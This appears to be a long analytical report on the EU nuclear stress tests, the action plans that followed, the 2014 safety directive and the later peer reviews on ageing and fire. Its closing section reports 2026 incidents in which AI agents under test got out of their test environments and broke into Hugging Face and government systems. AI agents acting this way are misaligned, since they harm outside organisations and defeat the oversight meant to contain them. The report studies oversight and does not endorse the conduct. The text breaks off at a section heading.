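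The second complaint does not fit the text well. The Commission's communication recommended that regulators analyse accidents at several reactors in more detail in their future safety reviews, and it repeated the Board's call for rescue teams and equipment that could quickly support a plant. ASN may have been looking at the annex, a one-page list of the main recommendations that omits both points. An agency that knew both subjects well could reasonably dislike their absence from the page busy ministers were most likely to read, but "ignore" was too strong a word.

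ASN's objection to the method was stronger. The Commission's staff did the cross-country comparison themselves, and the results depended on which features they chose to count and how they scored plants that met a standard by other means. The regulators had argued over every sentence of the April report until they agreed, but they saw the scoring for the comparison only when it was finished.

Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, was blunter. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK chief nuclear inspector's response to European Commission stress test report*, he wrote that the Commission's communication did not reflect the "evidence-based findings" of the stress tests or the conclusions of ENSREG, but he gave no example. His own reviews had found no fundamental weakness in British plants and no reason to curtail their operation, but the Commission had not claimed otherwise.

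Weightman then stressed that regulators must be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. He may have meant only Japan, which he mentioned next, but the remark could also apply to the Commission, whose double role in safety and promotion the Greens' experts had criticised in 2011. He said the directive recognised this principle, though the Commission had just called its provisions on the subject minimal.

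### The Commission's defence

Oettinger answered the headlines on 1 October by calling the stress tests "strict, serious and transparent". He said they showed "bluntly and objectively" where Europe was good and where it had to improve, and that the situation was generally satisfactory. His spokeswoman, Marlene Holzner, went further, telling reporters that for the first time in history people knew for every plant in Europe "whether these very high standards are actually used or not used".

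Her claim was partly right. Nobody had published such a comparison before, and readers could now easily see which plants lacked a backup control room. But her claim was weaker on earthquakes and floods because, according to the Commission's own technical summary, most countries had supplied no margins that anyone could verify.

### The opposite complaint

Many critics of nuclear power thought the Commission had been far too soft. On 2 October the Greens/EFA group called the exercise a "charade". Rebecca Harms, its co-president, said a serious exercise would have ended with a recommendation to close unsafe or ageing reactors. She repeated earlier objections that the tests had left out ageing, terrorism and human error.

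Harms also made the newer argument that owners would spend up to €25 billion only if they could run their reactors for longer than safety allowed, so the improvements might become an excuse for extending the lives of old plants. That worry is reasonable, because Hungary's regulator had tied its severe accident measures to longer operation, which made the plant better equipped and also kept it running.

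Her claim that there were "no real proposals for follow-up" was less fair. According to Digges, the draft asked for all the upgrades to be finished by 2015. In the final text, the Commission wanted national action plans by the end of 2012, a peer review of those plans early in 2013 and most of the improvements made by 2015.

In a June briefing, Greenpeace (2012) had described the tests as designed, intentionally or not, "not to be failed", because they had no pass mark. The lack of a pass mark weakens the regulators' best-known conclusion, that there was "no technical reason to close any plant", since each regulator had applied its own idea of what would justify a closure. The Commission had no power to set a common threshold, and it let the regulators' conclusion stand.

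### Expertise and distance

The regulators could tell minor findings, such as a missing label, from serious ones, such as a missing pump. They also knew that an estimate giving operators half an hour to act in a blackout depended on cautious assumptions. But each weakness in a plant was one that a regulator had accepted, often for decades, so regulators had reason to prefer calm wording and to dislike tables comparing their countries.

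The Commission had licensed no reactor, so it could point out that measures were decades late without accusing itself. But it had no independent means of finding things out. Its 14 reviewers had worked inside the regulators' teams, and it had no inspectors of its own because the member states had refused to let it have a corps of them in 2003. It could rearrange the regulators' evidence and judge it more severely, but it could hardly discover a problem that they had all missed.

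The Commission, like the regulators, had something to gain from the way the results were presented. In May, Oettinger had promised a stronger law, and a report full of shortcomings would help him to pass it. That is no reason to think the Commission invented any of them, since nearly all can be traced to the peer review. A body with technical skill and no stake in the outcome might have settled the argument, but the EU had none.

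The disagreement affected the next step less than the headlines suggested. ENSREG had agreed an action plan on 25 July, and each country was preparing its own list of improvements. ASN asked the heads of state and government to confirm the action plan at their summit on 18 and 19 October. The Commission asked them to commit their countries to carrying out the recommendations on ENSREG's timetable.

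## Were the safety improvements carried out?

Operators carried out many of the improvements, but the largest took years longer than the Commission wanted. Outsiders can follow the plans and deadlines closely, but find it harder to tell when a particular pump or flood wall was ready.

### Plans, questions and two workshops

ENSREG's action plan of July 2012 required each regulator to publish a national action plan by the end of the year. ENSREG wanted each plan to cover the regulator's own conclusions, the peer reviewers' recommendations, any further national decisions, and the lessons that members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety drew at an extra meeting that August. All 17 plans were online in English by January 2013. The public could comment for almost four weeks, and the countries sent one another written questions.

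From 22 to 26 April 2013, 64 experts met in Brussels, where each regulator presented its plan to all the others. Twelve rapporteurs worked in pairs, each covering up to three countries but never a member's own. With 17 plans to hear in five days and no plant visits, they could not examine any plan in depth, and ENSREG did not intend them to assess individual measures technically. ENSREG's *Rapporteurs' Report The Netherlands* opens with headings on whether the plan followed ENSREG's action plan and whether it gave enough information. If the imaginary riverside plant had been on the agenda, the peers could have asked whether the plan included raising the generators' air intake, and by when, but they would not have checked whether the new intake was high enough.

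The participants suggested another review in 2015 or later, once the results of important studies were available. The regulators updated their plans by the end of 2014, and an EU paper published by the United Nations (2015) confirms that the plans were reviewed at a second workshop in April 2015. *ROMANIA Presentation on the progress in the implementation* (2015), Romania's slides for the workshop, covers measures added, removed or modified, changes in the schedule, and the technical basis for the main changes. The second workshop was a harder test than the first because regulators had to explain any missed deadlines to their peers.

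Since then the checking has been mostly on paper. ENSREG now says countries can update their plans until they have carried out every recommendation, with status reports usually every two years. It lists an EU-level report for 2023. Peers still examine non-EU countries' action plans in person. According to the European Commission, an ENSREG team reviewed Armenia's progress in November 2025.

### The 2015 target

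In October 2012 the European Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total, an average of €76 million to €189 million per reactor. The national plans should have confirmed or corrected those figures, but ENSREG's summary of the plans contains no costs. The estimate may be too high for some countries because it came from France, which was building a hardened core. German plants already had much of the equipment that others were about to buy.

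The Commission also wanted the "vast majority" of the improvements in place by 2015. It proposed that the EU's leaders check progress by June 2014, but left monitoring to the member states. Six months later, according to ENSREG, the regulators' plans showed that countries expected to finish many actions by 2014, especially analyses and reviews, but to make the major modifications between 2015 and 2018. The latest date in any plan was 2020.

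A country could therefore meet the Commission's target and still lack the most important equipment. Suppose the riverside plant's plan has ten actions. Nine are studies and new procedures, completed by 2014, and the tenth is the generator on the hillside, which enters service in 2018. In 2015 the plan is 90% complete, but a flood of 6.6 metres would still knock out all the generators.

For six countries, the dates they gave in April 2013 can be set beside the date of their closing report:

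| Country | Planned completion, as of April 2013 | Closing report | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | End of 2017 | October 2023 | ENSREG |
| Czech Republic | End of 2017 | October 2023 | ENSREG |
| Finland | Most by the end of 2014, the rest by 2018 | March 2021 | ENSREG |
| France | 2018, with some work left to later safety reviews | December 2020 | ENSREG |
| Germany | 2013, with some work in 2014 or 2015 | December 2017 | The federal government and Länder |
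| Lithuania | Almost all by the end of 2013 | May 2018 | ENSREG |

A country may have finished the work well before the date of its closing report. But slow filing probably doesn't explain the gap of nearly six years in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. Bulgaria updated its plan in December 2021 and the Czech Republic in February 2022, which suggests that both still had actions open about four years after their deadlines.

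The other countries' target dates varied widely. The United Kingdom aimed for 2014, Romania for 2015, the Netherlands and Spain for 2016, Switzerland for 2017, and Hungary and Slovenia for 2018. Belgium planned to finish most of its actions in 2013 and three of them by 2017, but had not yet set dates for a few others. Slovakia would decide on further work after completing its analyses in 2015.

ENSREG's list of documents for Germany is incomplete. Its last entry dates from June 2015, but the German federal government and Länder (states) report on their joint information portal that there were updated plans in 2015 and 2016 and a completed one in December 2017. In a study of eleven plants in nine countries, Greenpeace (2021) complained that some countries had released no updates since 2015. That may be true of some, but a gap on ENSREG's website doesn't prove it. The gap in Germany's list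 is still a failure of transparency, because it misleads readers who rely on that website.

### France's hardened core

ASN, the French regulator, planned a hardened core of safety equipment that would include an extra generator and a separate emergency water supply for every reactor, and a new crisis centre for every site. All of it had to withstand natural hazards well beyond those the plants were designed for. The operator was also setting up a rapid response force, with its own crews and mobile equipment, that could reach a damaged site and work on all its reactors within 24 hours.

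The French schedule ran from 2012 to 2018. ENSREG wrote, apparently with some doubt, that it "seems ambitious" for such large modifications, and noted that some tasks belonged to the next periodic safety reviews and would not be finished in that time. ASN's *ENSREG and the European Commission adopt the NPP stress tests follow-up report* (2013) lists the ambitious deadlines among the plan's merits, as does ASN's next update (2014). After another update (ASN, 2017), France filed its final report in December 2020. This closed the European file, but some French reactors may still have lacked a complete hardened core, because the work left to the periodic reviews followed a separate timetable.

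### Filtered vents

Filtered vents release pressure from the containment through a filter, so that the building doesn't burst. The trade publication NS Energy reprinted the Commission staff's survey of the vents from October 2012, and ENSREG's findings from April 2013 show what each country then intended:

| Country | October 2012 | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | Scheduled | Going ahead promptly, with vents built to survive earthquakes |
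| Belgium | Planned for three older reactors, under study for the others | Design not settled, which put the target date at risk |
| Spain | Under consideration | Due in the last phase of the plan, by the end of 2016 |
| United Kingdom | Under consideration | Still under consideration |
| Ukraine | No plan | Approved for the larger reactors, undecided for the smaller ones |
| Hungary | No plan | Cooling the containment from outside instead |
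| France | Installed | Better filters under study |

ENSREG wrote that Ukraine had approved its vents just after Fukushima, which contradicts the Commission's finding that Ukraine had no plan or schedule for them. Ukraine may have approved the vents but not yet scheduled them, or the Commission's staff may have made the same kind of mistake they made about earthquake instruments.

ENSREG came closest to instructing a national regulator when it wrote that France should give "greater priority" to improving its filters, mainly so that they would catch more radioactive iodine. Only the French regulator, ASN, could order the work, and it replied that it would take a position after receiving studies from the operator, EDF, due by the end of 2013.

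### Tihange and the half-hour reactors

Belgium's clearest weakness in 2012 was the flood protection at Tihange, which covered only a flood expected about once in 400 years. ENSREG did not mention this in its published 2013 findings on Belgium. It reported that operators were completing the country's planned actions mostly on schedule, and it raised concerns only about the filtered vents. Until the defences were improved, the chance of a flood exceeding them was about 1.2% over any five years.

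The Belgian regulator, FANC, kept publishing progress reports on both Tihange and Doel, including *National progress report on the stress tests of nuclear power plants* (2014) and *Belgian Stress Tests* (2019). The 2019 report appeared two years after the last date in the 2013 plan. For security reasons, the 2014 report left out progress on aircraft crashes, cyber attacks and other man-made threats, so the public could not tell whether the extra questions Belgium had asked about them led to any improvements. Belgium's report for the 2026 meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which FANC prepared, has a separate section on preparing for the final shutdown of plants.

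At Olkiluoto in Finland and Forsmark in Sweden, staff might have only half an hour to act in a blackout. By April 2013 Finland had chosen to add a separate way of pumping water into the Olkiluoto reactors, using the firefighting system and booster pumps, and was considering steam-driven pumps for the first phase of an accident. Sweden was still studying the problem, and its plan consisted mainly of investigations to determine what to build. ENSREG urged Sweden to give high priority to independent core cooling, but the Swedish plan ran until 2020, later than most.

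### What moved the work and what held it up

Binding orders helped in some places. Ukraine made the schedule a condition of the operator's licence, and Spain's regulator issued specific technical instructions. But the Czech plan was also enforceable, and its closing report came nearly six years late. Belgium's operator was mostly on schedule in 2013 without a binding order. Close supervision may have mattered as much as legal force. Belgium's regulator, FANC, monitored the work closely, and the Dutch operator had to report every three months.

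According to ENSREG, the main causes of delay were the detailed analysis, design and regulatory approval that large modifications need, and in some cases manufacturers' limited capacity. It did not list money, although the Commission had asked for criteria to direct funds to the measures with the greatest benefit. Planned closures also limited which improvements were worth making. At Wylfa, an old British plant, the operator chose improvements it could make quickly, because the reactor would have closed before longer projects were finished. Finland told the workshop that Fukushima was not its only safety concern, and ENSREG said that maintaining everyday safety during such large programmes was a challenge.

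In April 2013 Greenpeace reviewed selected national plans. According to NS Energy's summary, it criticised quick actions with no guarantee that they were sufficient, as at Wylfa, and hazard studies that would take more than a decade, as at Cattenom in France. NS Energy objected that Greenpeace had not made clear why it picked the 13 plants it covered. The first criticism still has support from the regulators. Every country had bought mobile pumps, generators or similar equipment, often very soon after the accident, but in April 2013 ENSREG still counted writing requirements for the design and maintenance of such equipment as a challenge.

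### How much was Europe's doing?

Many of the improvements would have happened without the European exercise. After Chernobyl, German operators installed filtered vents and devices that remove hydrogen. Switzerland's national store of accident equipment at Reitnau was ready in June 2011, the month EU operators began their assessments. According to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013), ministers asked the chief nuclear inspector for a review immediately after Fukushima. ASN's *Stress Test News* includes an announcement from 3 January 2012 that French operators would have to strengthen their plants. The foreign reviewers were only beginning to read the French report at that time. ASN imposed the large-scale work in June 2012, a month before ENSREG agreed its action plan.

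Elsewhere the accident changed the timing or order of work already under way. The Czech Republic shortened some of its deadlines, and Ukraine revised the priorities of an existing programme. For Slovakia, ENSREG found that the stress tests "only confirmed that the right decisions had been taken" on several improvements that had already started as a result of the regulator's periodic reviews.

Counting entries in the plans does not show how much the European stress tests contributed. The Slovak plan did not clearly separate measures from before and after Fukushima, and the Swedish one did not link its actions to the peer reviewers' recommendations. There is also no good comparison group, since every EU country with operating plants took part. Russia assessed its plants by its own method and also found improvements to make, which suggests that regulators would have acted anyway, although the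 Commission noted that Russia had borrowed parts of the European specification.

The same difficulty arises within the EU. ASN's order of May 2011 was a national decision, but it told French operators to base their assessments on WENRA's draft questions, and those assessments led to the hardened core. The European exercise probably did more to shape the questions, and later to make regulators account publicly for their deadlines, than to determine which equipment operators bought. The French filters are the clearest case of peers pressing for particular equipment, but ASN still made the decision.

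## Did the stress tests make national regulators stronger and peer review permanent?

Peer review became permanent in 2014, when the EU's governments made it a recurring legal duty. Regulators have since reviewed one another's work on ageing reactors and fire safety. The same law gave national regulators stronger guarantees of independence, but there is much less evidence about how well those guarantees work.

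### The Commission's case for a new law

The Commission proposed the law on 17 October 2013, although the heads of government had asked for any proposals by the end of 2011. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) gives its reasons and describes the stress tests as useful but seriously limited. Countries had taken part voluntarily, so nobody could guarantee that they would make the improvements, and the tests had happened only once. The Commission also conceded to critics that the tests had left out ageing and human error.

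The Commission expected that if action were voluntary, the countries most likely to act would be those whose plants were already safer than average. This was too pessimistic about cheap measures, since every country had bought some mobile emergency equipment by April 2013. It was reasonably accurate for filtered vents, which some countries had fitted decades before others.

The Commission had also examined the draft laws that 21 member states sent it to implement the 2009 directive. None departed from the main requirements, but they differed so much on regulators' independence, legal powers, staff and money that the Commission doubted the directive could achieve its aims consistently. The directive had no benchmark for judging whether a regulator was truly independent, and its rules on independence fell short of the IAEA's 2010 requirements.

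Staff expertise also affects a regulator's independence. The Commission quoted the Japanese parliament's inquiry, which found in July 2012 that a lack of expertise resulted in "regulatory capture". A regulator whose staff can't check an operator's calculations has to take the operator's word for them, even if no minister interferes.

Of the 134 organisations and individuals that answered the Commission's public consultation, more than 90% thought common European rules were important and 76% wanted stronger ones, though the nuclear industry was divided. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

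The Commission considered options ranging from keeping the existing rules to "more profound reforms". It chose to strengthen the directive and avoided "wholly new or unfamiliar approaches" because they might destabilise the countries that already regulated best. This was probably also the most that governments would accept after the failure of its 2003 plan for European inspectors. The stronger directive still included common safety criteria for the whole EU and procedures for checking that countries applied them.

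### What the governments adopted

The European Parliament backed the proposal with amendments on 2 April 2014, by 438 votes to 154 with 37 abstentions, according to the legislative database Parltrack. The vote was advisory. The member states' ministers adopted Directive 2014/87/Euratom on 8 July, and governments had until 15 August 2017 to write it into national law.

Article 5 of the amended law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), now sets out what independence requires. A regulator may not seek or take instructions from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have its own budget, enough qualified staff, and procedures for preventing and resolving conflicts of interest. It must be able to publish safety information without another body's clearance, unless publication would harm security or a similar interest.

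These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong in Japan, where NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. They still allow a government to put its regulator inside a ministry that doesn't promote nuclear power. Germany's environment ministry, for example, acts as the federal nuclear regulator, and one of its officials led a team in the recent review of fire protection.

Article 8 deals with transparency. The 2009 text did not require operators to inform the public, but the new one does. Operators and regulators must tell the public about normal operation and promptly inform both the public and nearby countries' regulators about accidents. The public must also have a chance to take part in licensing decisions.

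According to the German environment ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, the amended directive contained substantive technical rules for the first time. The main rule, in Article 8a, is that plants must be designed and run to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid radioactive releases that come too early for off-site emergency measures or are too large for protective measures to stay limited in area or time. New plants must meet this objective in full, while for existing plants it is a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements.

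Article 8e covers peer review, which now takes three forms:

- The ten-yearly reviews of each state's regulator and legal framework continue, as under the 2009 directive.
- At least every six years, starting in 2017, the states must together review one technical topic. This is the *topical peer review*.
- After an accident serious enough to require protective measures outside the site, the state concerned must invite an international review without undue delay.

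The accident clause turns part of what Europe improvised in 2011 into a permanent duty, but only for the country where the accident happens. It wouldn't require France or Spain to repeat the stress tests after an accident in Slovakia.

### What the governments left out

The adopted directive did not keep the common criteria and European checks in the form the Commission preferred. It sets no numerical hazard level, such as a 10,000-year flood, that plants must withstand. Under Article 8e, other states review a country's work and the Commission attends "as observer". Each state must then take "appropriate" follow-up measures, but the article does not define "appropriate".

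The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking Euratom law, and in 2013 it stressed this advantage over international conventions. A state that refused to take part in a topical review would clearly be in breach, but the Commission would find it much harder to pursue a state that took part and then replaced its fire detectors slowly.

The preamble also settles a point in the regulators' favour by stating that the summary report of a topical review "should not aim to rank the safety of nuclear installations". The October 2012 quarrel over the Commission's comparison of reactors probably influenced this wording. Soon after the law was adopted, the Belgian jurist Dehousse concluded that it still reflected the ambiguity of the whole Euratom system. He wrote that peer review "remains a very peculiar mechanism that deserves more attention".

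### Ageing, the first topic

Critics' strongest complaint had been that the stress tests ignored ageing, and the regulators chose ageing management as their first topic. Ageing management is how operators find, measure and control wear in a plant's parts. According to an ENSREG factsheet, the review covered power reactors as well as research reactors above one megawatt of thermal power.

According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, 19 countries took part between 2016 and 2018: 16 EU members, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Like the stress tests, the process began with self-assessments, national reports and a desk review. Reviewers and members of the public sent in more than 2,300 questions, and about 140 experts met for a week in May 2018 to discuss the answers. ENSREG approved the final report in October.

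The reviewers identified four subjects that needed work across Europe: overall ageing management programmes, buried or otherwise hidden pipes, reactor pressure vessels, and concrete containments. The countries then committed to measures such as better inspection of hidden pipes and checks that cables would work in extreme accidents.

The peer reviewers therefore covered the topic the critics had wanted, six years late. But they reviewed how countries manage ageing mostly by reading documents and tested no steel themselves, so they could not have found flaws like those in Doel 3's pressure vessel.

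### Fire, the second topic

ENSREG chose fire as the subject for peer review in November 2020. A fire can disable several safety systems at once, and none of Europe's reviews since Fukushima had covered it. The subject was also "technologically neutral", in ENSREG's words, so countries with only a research reactor or a waste store could take part as easily as those with nuclear power plants.

According to ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025), each regulator chose which installations to report on, and its findings were meant to apply to similar ones too. A board of seven senior regulators and a Commission manager could recommend additions, but the national regulators decided. The final selection had 122 installations in 22 countries. In the 2012 stress tests, by contrast, each visiting team picked the plant it would see.

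The national reports came out in November 2023, except Ukraine's, which followed in March 2024. A team of 42 experts, six rapporteurs and the board then examined the reports. Four of the experts that ENSREG lists worked for the Commission, compared with 14 reviewers in 2012. Two workshops followed in Luxembourg in September and October 2024, one on shared themes and one on the individual countries. Operators attended both in almost the same numbers as regulators.

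| | Stress tests | Ageing review | Fire review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2012 | 2016–2018 | 2020–2025 |
| Countries | 17 | 19 | 22 |
| Written questions | 2,014 | More than 2,300 | 2,691 |
| Visits | Every country, with at least one plant in each | None listed | A few research reactors |
| Were EU members obliged to take part? | No | Yes | Yes |

Peer review took longer once it became a duty. The stress tests took 13 months from the leaders' mandate to an endorsed peer review report, while the fire review took four and a half years from the choice of topic to the final report. The longer timetable allowed two workshops, but the peers visited no power reactors, so they relied even more on written answers than in 2012.

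Some leaders of national regulators still help run the peer reviews. The Spanish regulator, CSN (2024), reported that its president, Juan Carlos Lentijo, who was also chairman of ENSREG, gave the opening speech at the workshop on shared themes.

### What the peers added

ENSREG listed 56 *areas for improvement*, each tied to a particular installation or group of installations, and 39 areas of good performance. Its website gives 54 and 38 without explaining the difference, but the annex to the report contains 56 areas for improvement.

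For each weakness, the annex also shows whether the country had already mentioned it in its own report. Countries had declared 43 of the 56, and peer reviewers added the other 13. The reviewers had asked 1,941 questions, or about 150 for each new weakness. That is a modest rate, but many of the questions were only meant to clarify the reports, and regulators may have been more candid because they knew that foreign experts would read their reports.

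Four of the 13 additions concern fires and earthquakes together:

| Plant | What the peers added |
|---|---|
| Borssele, Netherlands | An earthquake could disable the automatic extinguishing systems |
| Cernavoda, Romania | The operator did not systematically consider fires combined with earthquakes |
| Loviisa and Olkiluoto, Finland | Fire analyses should include fires that an earthquake starts |
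| Paks, Hungary | Detectors in some buildings were not built to survive an earthquake |

An earthquake can start fires in several places at once, but fire analyses generally assume only one. ENSREG wrote that most countries have analysed fires caused by earthquakes at least since Fukushima and the stress tests. The four additions show where that work was still incomplete twelve years later.

In 2012 Hungary was ahead of its neighbours in preparing for severe accidents, but in the later fire review it received three of the peers' 13 additions, tied with the Netherlands for the most. A regulator that is strict on one subject can miss things on another, so recurring reviews need to change topics.

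The peer reviewers added nothing to what the French, German, British, Spanish and Swedish regulators had declared. Germany and Sweden had no areas for improvement. France had two, both at fuel factories. It also had seven of the 39 areas of good performance, more than any other country. A French regulator chaired the board, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Électricité de France burns full-scale mock-ups of plant rooms to test its assumptions, which few operators could match. In 2012, reviewers under another French chairman criticised France's earthquake methods.

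An area for improvement is a practice that is expected to improve, judged against what reviewers "generally observed in other participating countries", so a weakness that most countries share can't easily count as a national failing. ENSREG puts such problems on a separate list of European *challenges*, which no single regulator has to answer for. In the fire review, that list had three entries: a shared database of fires, detailed guidelines for fire analysis, and new ignition sources such as lithium-ion batteries.

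### Plainer about equipment than about regulators

The 2025 list is easier to read than the country reports of 2012, and often blunter. It lists a "Lack of automatic extinguishing systems" at a Polish research reactor. At Cernavoda 1, which has been running since 1996, the hydrants and piping were "not yet installed in the Reactor Building". The entry for Borssele reads "Automatic fire suppression is not guaranteed in case of SSE". SSE is the earthquake after which the plant must still be able to shut down safely.

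Other entries are worded as cautiously as anything from 2012. All Swiss nuclear power plants have "a need to reassess the detection strategy" in rooms with high radiation, and the entry for Paks is almost identical. ENSREG's overall verdict that "no critical deficiencies were identified" is even blander. In 2012 the peer reviewers at least wrote of "no satisfactory evidence" on British flood margins.

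Almost none of the entries concern the regulators themselves. An entry may list an obsolete detector, but not the regulator's failure to prevent the problem. The Czech Republic's own report identified the state's majority ownership of the operator, ČEZ, as a source of legal requirements that slowed changes at its plants. The summary list omits this and includes only one Czech weakness, an obsolete extinguishing system at Dukovany.

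As in the stress tests, the peer reviewers also found that countries' calculations did not match. Engineers estimate how often each kind of event would damage a reactor's core. Fire's share of the total ranged from 1% to 60%, and ENSREG could not use the national reports to explain the differences, even between similar reactors.

The percentage of a plant's risk that comes from fire is of little use for judging safety without the total risk. Suppose fire causes 60% of the risk at a plant with a total risk of one core-damage accident in a million years, so its fire risk is 0.6 in a million per year. Fire risk is higher, at 1 in a million per year, at a plant where fire causes only 10% of a total risk of one in 100,000 years. The Czech regulator gave both numbers for Dukovany, a total of 3.42 in a million per year and a fire share of 20.3%, so fire accounts for about 0.7 in a million. Readers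 can compare plants only if every country publishes both figures and calculates them in the same way.

### What outsiders could find out

Members of the public and campaign groups could question the national reports in writing, and the regulators had to publish their replies. Outsiders sent 130 of the 2,691 questions, about 5%. ENSREG had expected more interest because fire is a familiar subject.

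One questioner was Oda Becker, who had worked on both of the main critical studies of the stress tests. Becker (2025), in *Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection*, reviewed the answers for the Joint Project, a group that campaigns on nuclear risk. Many of the answers were useful. The Bulgarian regulator told her that 84 defects had affected the availability of fire safety equipment at Kozloduy 5 and 6, and that fire accounted for 26% of the estimated risk to the spent fuel pool. She welcomed some of Bulgaria's rules and thought the country would correct its declared weaknesses in good time.

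But neither Bulgaria nor the Czech Republic told Becker how much radioactive material might escape after an aircraft crash. Bulgaria put the yearly chance of a fire from a large airliner's fuel at 2.68 in 10 million, or about once in 3.7 million years, and called that relatively high, but did not describe the consequences. Becker had asked about a real weakness, because the peer reviewers had found that countries' estimates of radioactive releases varied widely. In 2012 the regulators could reply that aircraft crashes were outside the scope of the stress tests. Several countries had analysed such crashes in the fire review, but the public still could not learn the consequences for Bulgaria or the Czech Republic.

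The European Court of Auditors (2020) examined the Commission's work under the Euratom Treaty but not how member states apply the nuclear safety rules. The court found that the Commission was meeting its obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Commission contributes to nuclear safety in EU*, and recommended that it update how it checks whether governments have written the directives into national law. The audit can't show whether any regulator became more independent after 2014. The ten-yearly reviews of national frameworks address that question more directly, but the state under review invites the experts and decides which parts of its system they see.

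### The follow-up in 2025 and 2026

ENSREG issued the 22 country reports on fire safety in 2025, according to its *Country specific reports TPR II*. Each country then had to write a national action plan, as after the stress tests. Britain has written its plan, which Fire Safety Matters' *ONR confirms robust sector fire safety standards* describes as a response to the findings. In July 2026, ENSREG's *EU-level reports TPR II* still said that ENSREG would publish its own plan and the national ones "when available in 2025-26".

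In 2012 all 17 countries wrote their plans within about eight months of the peer review report. The pace may be slower now because a routine review is less urgent, and a plant with an old detector is not in immediate danger. The delay also makes outsiders wait longer to see whether the peers' additions lead to any work.

The regulators found the review hard to staff. ENSREG's board wrote that it had required "significant resources" and that it was difficult to cover a wide technical scope with few experts. The 2012 board had thought its review could not be repeated often, and the lighter format was partly a response to that concern. The next topical review should run from 2027 to 2031, and ENSREG is still discussing its topic.

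### Countries outside the EU

The peer reviews have included countries that don't have to take part. ONR's *Second Topical Peer Review on fire safety published* (2023) reports that Britain, now an observer at ENSREG, joined the fire review voluntarily. So did Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, and all four supplied experts. Türkiye's regulator had to accept a finding that its research reactor needed a new fire safety analysis. The reviewers also praised the fire brigade at Akkuyu, the country's first nuclear power plant.

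These countries have a good reason to volunteer, because they gain access to other regulators' experience and a say in the reviews. The stress tests also spread beyond the countries that had joined in 2011. ENSREG lists Armenia, Belarus and Türkiye, and European experts reviewed Taiwan's tests in 2013.

Belarus took part reluctantly. It built its first nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, over Lithuania's strong objections. It agreed to a stress test, and an ENSREG team visited in March 2018 and published its recommendations that summer. Belarus then wrote an action plan, but it connected the first reactor to the grid in November 2020, three months before a European team came to the site to check on the plan. The reactor began commercial operation in June 2021.

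Peer review got foreign experts into a Belarusian plant that Lithuania could not inspect, and it produced a public list of improvements against which others could judge Belarus. But it could not delay the plant's start-up. EU members are only slightly more exposed to pressure from their peers. Reviewers cannot stop a reactor in France either, but unlike Belarus, a French government that ignored them would face the same regulators at the next review, and the Commission could take it to court.

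The EU has paid for nuclear safety work in several non-member countries, including Armenia. The European Court of Auditors (2026) examined this support from 2014 to 2024. It concluded that the lack of an up-to-date strategy and poor monitoring of the projects had made the support less effective, according to World Nuclear News' *EC needs strategy in efforts to improve global nuclear safety, say auditors*.

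## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026, and did anyone review the overseers?

In July 2026, AI systems that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute also disclosed incidents. The companies investigated themselves, three outside researchers examined part of the OpenAI case, and authorities in Washington and Brussels demanded documents. Unlike the foreign reviews of nuclear regulators in 2012, none of these inquiries checked the work of another country's overseer.

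The companies involved are *frontier AI developers*, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an *AI agent* as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. It might search the web, write a program and run it without anyone approving each step. An *AI safety or security institute* is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to license or forbid them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets the models it tests under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. That makes it more like a testing laboratory than a nuclear regulator.

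### The incidents

Most of the incidents began during tests. Developers test how well a new model can hack by giving it problems to solve in a closed computer environment, with some of the model's usual protections switched off. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had broken into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and data.

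Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

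The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because the victim went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

The number of known targets kept growing. On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of outside organisations of harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and that some of the websites involved belonged to governments. OpenAI generally withheld names to protect those affected, but MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that newspapers named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), from the incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, also links OpenAI's agents to a portal of Medicare, Australia's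 public health insurance scheme.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column in SC Media.

Several of the incidents happened during tests run by one contractor, Irregular. In late July it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular traced all four companies' breaches to one issue. The companies still informed the public separately, with Google last. The attack on Hugging Face was a different failure, in an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

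Someone who read only one company's notice could not have known that the same faulty test had affected its competitors. The nuclear reviewers avoided this problem by comparing countries.

### Six days at OpenAI

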